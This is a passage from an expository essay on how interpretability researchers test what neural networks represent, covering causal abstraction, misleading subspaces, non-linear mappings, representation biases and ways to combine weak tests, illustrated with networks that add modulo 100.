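Researchers start with a proposed algorithm, written as a set of variables with rules for calculating each one from earlier ones. They then map each variable to a part of the network's internal state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that, in practice, researchers measure the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network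 give the same answer.

This method could help determine whether a network that adds modulo 100 works like the sorting counter described earlier. Suppose the tester copies part of the state from a run of 40 + 12 into a run of 37 + 85. If that part encodes the first number, the network should compute 40 + 85 and output 25. If it encodes the second number, the network should compute 37 + 12 and output 49. If it encodes the larger number, 40 should replace 85, and the output should be 77. If the last prediction held repeatedly, that would be evidence that the network sorts the numbers, provided that the mapping itself does not sort them.

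### Misleading subspaces

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change the answer as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that subspace. This can happen when the patched direction combines two others. One is *disconnected*, meaning it differs between the two runs but doesn't affect later layers. The other is *dormant*, meaning it is the same in both runs but would affect the answer if it changed.

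Suppose the state in run A is $(1, 0)$ and the state in run B is $(-1, 0)$, where the first number gives the position along the disconnected direction and the second along the dormant one. The tester patches from A into B along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two states' positions along $v$, the patched state is

$$(-1,0) + (p_A - p_B)v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,1)$$

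The patch activates the dormant direction, which could make the network give A's answer. But that direction was inactive in both original runs, so it can't explain why their answers differed.

Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a language model's MLP layers, where many directions of the hidden state have no effect on the layer's output. They argue that it is less likely in the running sum, where they found a subspace that passed further tests. Researchers can check for this problem by removing the disconnected part of a subspace and patching again. In the example, only the dormant direction would remain. Since it has the same value in both runs, the patch would have no effect, which would reveal the problem.

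The membership subspace is probably less vulnerable because it lies in the output of an attention layer, which goes directly into the running sum. The probes also provide evidence independent of the patching test, but they don't replace this check.

### When every algorithm fits every network

Researchers who look for causal abstractions usually allow only linear mappings between the network and the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the method becomes trivial without this restriction. If the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task.

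The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer has states that can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. It also assumes the inputs can be listed one by one, as they can for text or for sums in $C_{100}$.

The problem also arises in experiments. Using a flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to a small untrained network on over 80% of interventions in a yes-or-no task. With untrained language models, they reached nearly 100% on a task that required completing a sentence with the right name. These networks couldn't solve their tasks, so the mapping must have supplied much of the algorithm.

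If a network adds perfectly and every layer preserves the order of the numbers, a sufficiently flexible mapping could match it to the plain counter and the sorting counter equally well. A match with the sorting counter would then not be evidence about whether the network represents commutativity. But the theorem doesn't apply to a network that discards the order. If the first layer produces the same state for 40 + 12 and 12 + 40, no mapping can recover from that state which number came first, so the network can't be matched to an algorithm that requires the first number at a later step.

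Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that some definitions of computation are so loose that almost any physical system satisfies them. For example, a rock passes through a series of states as it warms in the sun. If we can label these states however we like, we can match them to the successive states of a computer program, but it would be absurd to say that the rock is running the program.

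David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. The parts of the system must affect each other as the parts of the program do, even in circumstances that never arise. This excludes the rock but not the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which preserve the effects of interventions. Their result is therefore a stronger version of Putnam's challenge.

The usual reply is that the mapping must be simple, because a complicated mapping can carry out part of the algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can learn the task it is supposed to detect. With a linear mapping, the network must do more of the computation. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings became more successful during training at roughly the same rate as the language model itself improved, while a complex mapping succeeded from the start.

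This reply is reasonable, but nobody has established exactly how simple a mapping must be. Some small networks store information in a non-linear form, which linear mappings would miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear mappings can also link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

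Geiger and colleagues suggest keeping a broad definition of implementation but requiring more of an explanation. On their view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour well if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. This requirement would exclude some of the artificial matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, it matched the algorithm poorly on sentences with a different set.

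A flexible mapping could fit all 10,000 sums in $C_{100}$, leaving no new inputs to test it on. The tester should therefore hold some numbers back, as with probes. Similarly, the membership subspace in *In-Context Algebra* could be trained only on cyclic groups and tested on dihedral ones. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the 99.8% could come just from training the subspace.

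## When the tests disagree, and how to combine them

In the networks that Kvinge and colleagues trained, probes often identified pairs of subgroup members, yet the networks were no more accurate on those pairs than on others. Tests of the same property can disagree because networks with identical outputs may differ internally, and because a property may be much easier or harder to detect in the internal states than its role in producing the output would suggest. The worked examples and probabilities for group networks below are direct calculations unless a source is named.

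### The same outputs from different internal states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network's internal states have once its outputs are fixed. They studied two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the internal state, and multiply that state by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

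$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

The new weights give the same output, but they change the internal state from $h$ to $Qh$, which may be stretched or skewed. For a network that had learned the positions of several items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the items' internal states in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ produces a different function with the same internal states.

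A nonlinear network's internal states can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its internal states for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. This didn't change the predicted class of any image in the training set.

This freedom can defeat the similarity test for commutativity. In an MLP that replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing any output. Suppose a layer has four units with these activations:

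| Sum | Unit for the pair 37 and 85 | Unit for the pair 40 and 82 | Unit for "smaller number first" | Unit for "larger number first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 + 85 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 85 + 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40 + 82 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The state for 37 + 85 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the state for 85 + 37 and 0.01 with the state for 40 + 82. Rescaling the last two units by 100 swaps the two similarities. The test result would be evidence for commutativity before the rescaling and against it afterwards, although the network gives the same answers throughout.

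A linear probe is less vulnerable because it can adjust its weights to undo the rescaling. But Braun and colleagues also describe adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. If such units responded to pairs of even numbers, a probe would detect the subgroup even though no later layer could use the information.

The main objection is that training doesn't choose among these networks at random. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how a network reaches its solution. They also prove that all the linear networks with the smallest total squared weights for a given task have the same pattern of similarities, which the training data determine. Kvinge's team used weight decay, which favours small weights, so their networks are unlikely to contain arbitrary patterns like the elephant. But the uniqueness result doesn't extend to non-linear networks in general. For example,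 ordinary training produced both the Clock and Pizza networks, which add in different ways.

### Orderly and fractured networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. A small neural network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, like a complete table of sums in $C_{100}$. Left-right symmetry in a picture is much like commutativity, since mirroring a pixel's position leaves its colour the same, just as swapping two numbers leaves their sum the same.

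Kumar and colleagues chose an evolved network that draws a nearly symmetric skull. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside. Symmetric patterns appear in the evolved network's early layers and persist, while the trained network doesn't seem to treat the two sides as symmetric until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but similar changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways.

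They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means things that should vary independently affect each other. They describe the evolved network as close to the opposite, a unified factored representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains the contrast by noting that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still differ under intervention.

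Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network would look orderly if its states were viewed along different axes. They tried another set of axes and also changed the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. The second check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A remaining concern is that the paper analyses only three pictures in depth, largely by eye, and the evolved networks came from a long process in which people selected pictures they liked.

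It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its units became symmetric, though the network was only partly orderly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to have internal states that a second network could easily compress. This made the internals of a network that draws a butterfly more regular while leaving its picture almost unchanged. When the same method was used to train a transformer on division modulo 97, the median run generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone.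 Gradient descent can therefore produce orderly networks, but these results also confirm that a network's outputs don't determine its internal organisation.

The difference can show up in behaviour after further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared two kinds of network that compute $|x|$, a number without its sign. They built one by hand from $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, so that later layers handle both signs together, and trained the others from examples. They then retrained each network on positive numbers only, gradually changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. After 20 cycles, the hand-built network was still much more accurate than the trained ones on negative numbers. Evans had this kind of evidence from learning and loss in mind.

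The advantage depended on the new task. After retraining on a sawtooth pattern, which doesn't share the symmetry of $|x|$, the hand-built network forgot more than the others. Trained networks also forgot much less when the new task only rescaled the output and the practice inputs included both signs, because any such network can rescale its output by changing its last weights. A version of this test for groups would need a task that the last layer can't extend to both orders of a pair unless earlier layers already link them, such as the random labels for unordered pairs suggested earlier.

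Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage for the evolved picture networks. In most of these tests, the target pictures came from varying one weight of the evolved network, which might have made the task easy for that network. In the skull test, however, that weight was not among those that changed most during retraining. The advantage also appeared with new targets from an image-editing model, though some of these worked better than others.

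### Conspicuous properties and important ones

A network can also represent one property much more strongly than another that is equally useful. *Representation biases* describes an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* in which a network answered two independent yes-or-no questions about lists of binary digits. One answer was a simple linear function of the digits, and the other was highly non-linear. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance in the internal states, while the non-linear answer explained only about 5%.

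Suppose we subtract the average state, scale the states to equal length and assume that they are unrelated apart from the answers to the two questions. The states for two inputs with the same answers to both questions then have an expected cosine similarity of 0.55. This falls to 0.45 if only the hard answer differs, and to −0.45 if only the easy answer differs. A tester relying on similarity would barely notice the hard property, although it determines half of the network's output.

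Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. The network that answered both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained on the same hard questions resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier questions.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy properties first. Training on the hard question first narrowed it. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways that produce different patterns of activity, which spreads the signal over more directions. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two statements is true with its internal boundaries in different places.

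In a group network, the parity of each input is easy to compute, while the parity of the answer is hard. The network's internal states might therefore reflect the parities of the inputs much more strongly than the parity of the answer, even if the answer's parity matters more for the output. A probe for pairs of even numbers may succeed partly because that property is easy to compute.

One could object that "bias" is the wrong word, because the internal states differ for a good reason. The two properties require different computations, and altering the effect of the stronger one may take a larger change to the states. *Representation biases* accepts this but replies, rightly it seems, that researchers will still draw biased conclusions if they treat variance as a measure of importance.

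Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers tend to intervene on properties they have already found by other methods. *Representation biases* recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, to show what the known properties fail to explain. This is realistic for a network trained on $C_{100}$, since a tester can check whether the known properties account for all 10,000 answers.

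### Computing with encrypted states

In the extreme case, a system could use information that no ordinary probe can find. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting them. Decrypting the output of any step gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data.

In a toy version that uses $C_{100}$, we hide 37 and 85 by adding the secret numbers 50 and 61, which gives 87 and 46 modulo 100. Adding 87 and 46 gives 33. The secret numbers add up to 11, and subtracting this from 33 gives the correct answer, 22. If the secret numbers are random and change every time, someone who sees only 87 and 46 learns nothing about 37 and 85. Practical schemes are far more complicated and can handle multiplication as well as addition.

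In such a system, a linear probe for even numbers would do no better than guessing, and the states for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 need not be similar, even though the system would use both numbers to compute the answer. We have no reason to expect training to produce encryption in a small group network, and *Representation biases* notes that these methods are too slow for many practical uses. But the example proves that a system can use a property even when a probe for it fails.

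### What the subgroup results can mean

Probe scores varied a lot between accurate networks. Stretching or skewing the internal states can't explain this, because a linear probe could compensate for either. The networks probably differ in how much information about the inputs they keep, or in whether a linear probe can read that information.

The successful probes are also consistent with the lack of any advantage in accuracy on sums of two even numbers. A network that uses parity to narrow down its answers benefits on every sum, so it has no particular advantage on those. Neither does a network that keeps the parities of its inputs but never uses them. A probe could succeed on both, so the two results together don't show whether the tested networks use subgroup membership.

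Changing the parity of one input in the network's internal state would help to decide whether the network uses parity. If it does, its answer should often switch between even and odd.

### Testing a list of requirements

One way to combine tests is to start with a theory of what a concept requires and design a test for each requirement. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) does this using Jerry Fodor's theory that concepts are symbols which combine to form more complex ones. Lovering and Pavlick trained several kinds of network on a simple visual task and checked whether their behaviour was consistent with the theory. The networks did well on tests of whether concepts were connected to the visual input, separate from one another and reusable. The tests left open important questions about whether the concepts played the right causal role, and Lovering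 and Pavlick concluded that answering them would take new methods for analysing internal states.

This approach prevents a network's success on some requirements from hiding a lack of evidence on another. If a concept must help cause the output, successful tests of reuse cannot make up for missing evidence about causes. The weakness is that the list depends on Fodor's account being right, and someone who rejects that account would choose different requirements.

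The table below sorts Kvinge and colleagues' seven tests by the philosophical criteria discussed earlier.

| Property | Test and result | Main missing control | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Reversed sums get the same answer more often than other sums of equal value | Compare sums whose reverse was in training with sums whose reverse wasn't | Whether the two answers have a common cause |
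| Commutativity | With an unseen element, the two orders agree more often than 1% of the time | Agreement between mismatched pairs of sums | Whether the two answers have a common cause |
| Commutativity | Reversed sums have more similar internal states than other sums of equal value | The same network before training, and one trained on subtraction | Whether the states discard information about order |
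| Identity | No advantage in accuracy | A network known to have a shortcut for the identity | Whether the network uses a separate rule for the identity |
| Identity | Failure with unseen elements | A way for the network to identify the new element | Almost nothing, because the test may be impossible to pass |
| Subgroup membership | No advantage in accuracy | The share of wrong answers that fall in the correct coset | Whether the network learns the subgroup's products separately |
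| Subgroup membership | Probes do better on subgroups than on random sets | Cosets, and elements that are new to the probe | Whether the states carry the information in a usable form |

None of the tests intervenes on an internal state, so none directly addresses Harding's criteria of use and misrepresentation. The evidence from internal states reaches at most Level 2 in Baker and colleagues' terms.

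### Agreement between different methods

Psychologists have long had to measure traits they can't observe directly. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. If the measurements are valid, scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate, and more strongly than scores for different traits do, even when those share a method. Otherwise the scores may reflect the method more than the trait. For example, if questionnaires for anxiety and honesty correlate more strongly with each other than either does with an observer's ratings of the same trait, they may mainly measure how people fill in questionnaires.

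The results from the group networks raise a similar concern. The three tests that compare reversed problems were all positive, the three that measure accuracy on selected problems were all negative, and the seventh test, the probe, was positive. The type of test therefore predicts all seven results, but the property being tested doesn't, since the two tests for subgroups disagreed. Seven results are too few to show that the methods caused this pattern, especially as the tests were grouped by type after the results were known. But the pattern makes it risky to conclude that networks learn commutativity more readily than the identity.

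To separate the properties from the methods, a tester could apply the same methods to more of the properties. Comparing accuracy on sums whose reverse was in training with accuracy on sums whose reverse wasn't would test commutativity. Comparing answers to reversed problems could test the identity in $S_6$, where the identity commutes with every element but most pairs of elements don't commute. The tester would check whether a network gives the same answer to $g * e$ and $e * g$ more often than it does to the two orders of other commuting pairs. With 80% of the table used for training, both orders would be in each network's test set for only about 29 elements $g$, so the tester would need to combine results from several networks.

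Comparing training runs could also help show whether two tests measure the same thing. Kvinge and colleagues recommend training many networks with different settings and starting points, because the structure they could extract varied even when the settings were the same. If symmetric consistency and internal similarity both measure a learned link between the two orders, networks that score high on one should tend to score high on the other, and the two scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the subgroup probe's score. About 30 networks would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The tester should use one architecture and compare networks at similar levels of accuracy, since differences in either could make unrelated scores rise together.

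### When weak results add up

Kvinge and colleagues consider each of their three tests for commutativity weak on its own, but argue that together they suggest the networks capture something fundamental about cyclic groups. Weak evidence can add up in this way only if the tests are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a network that has learned to link the two orders always passes these tests. A network that has learned nothing about order passes all of them with probability $d$ because of its design. Otherwise, it passes each test by chance with probability $c$, independently of the others. After $n$ positive results, the evidence favours learning by a ratio of

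$$\frac{1}{d + (1-d)c^n}$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.25 and $c$ is 0.1. One positive result gives a ratio of 3.1. Three give a ratio just under 4, and no number of further tests can raise it above $1/d$, which is 4. If each test had the same error rate but the errors were independent, three positive results would give a ratio of 29. Starting from even odds, the probability that the network had learned the link after three positive results would be 80% with dependent errors and 97% with independent ones.

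The three commutativity tests share a possible source of error. The untrained transformer layer described earlier ignores order, so with random output weights it would typically pass all three. The trained transformers did not ignore order completely, but a weaker tendency to ignore it could have contributed to all three of their results. Together, the results are therefore stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but weaker than three independent results would be.

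Removing a shared source of error can help more than adding another test. If a comparison with subtraction reduced $d$ from 0.25 to 0.05, the same three positive results would give a ratio of about 20. Testing MLPs, whose design doesn't favour agreement between the orders, would also help. Kvinge and colleagues say MLPs also appear to learn some notion of commutativity, but don't plot those results.

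The two negative results for the identity together aren't much stronger evidence than the other test's result alone either, because failing the test with unseen elements is almost no evidence about whether the network represents the identity.

A stronger combination for commutativity would use tests with different weaknesses. In an MLP, comparing sums whose reverse was in training with sums whose reverse wasn't would largely avoid both misread numbers and the effects of a transformer's design. An intervention could then show whether the same internal state influences the answers to a sum and its reverse. A misleading subspace could distort that result, but this error would have no obvious connection to those that could affect the comparison.
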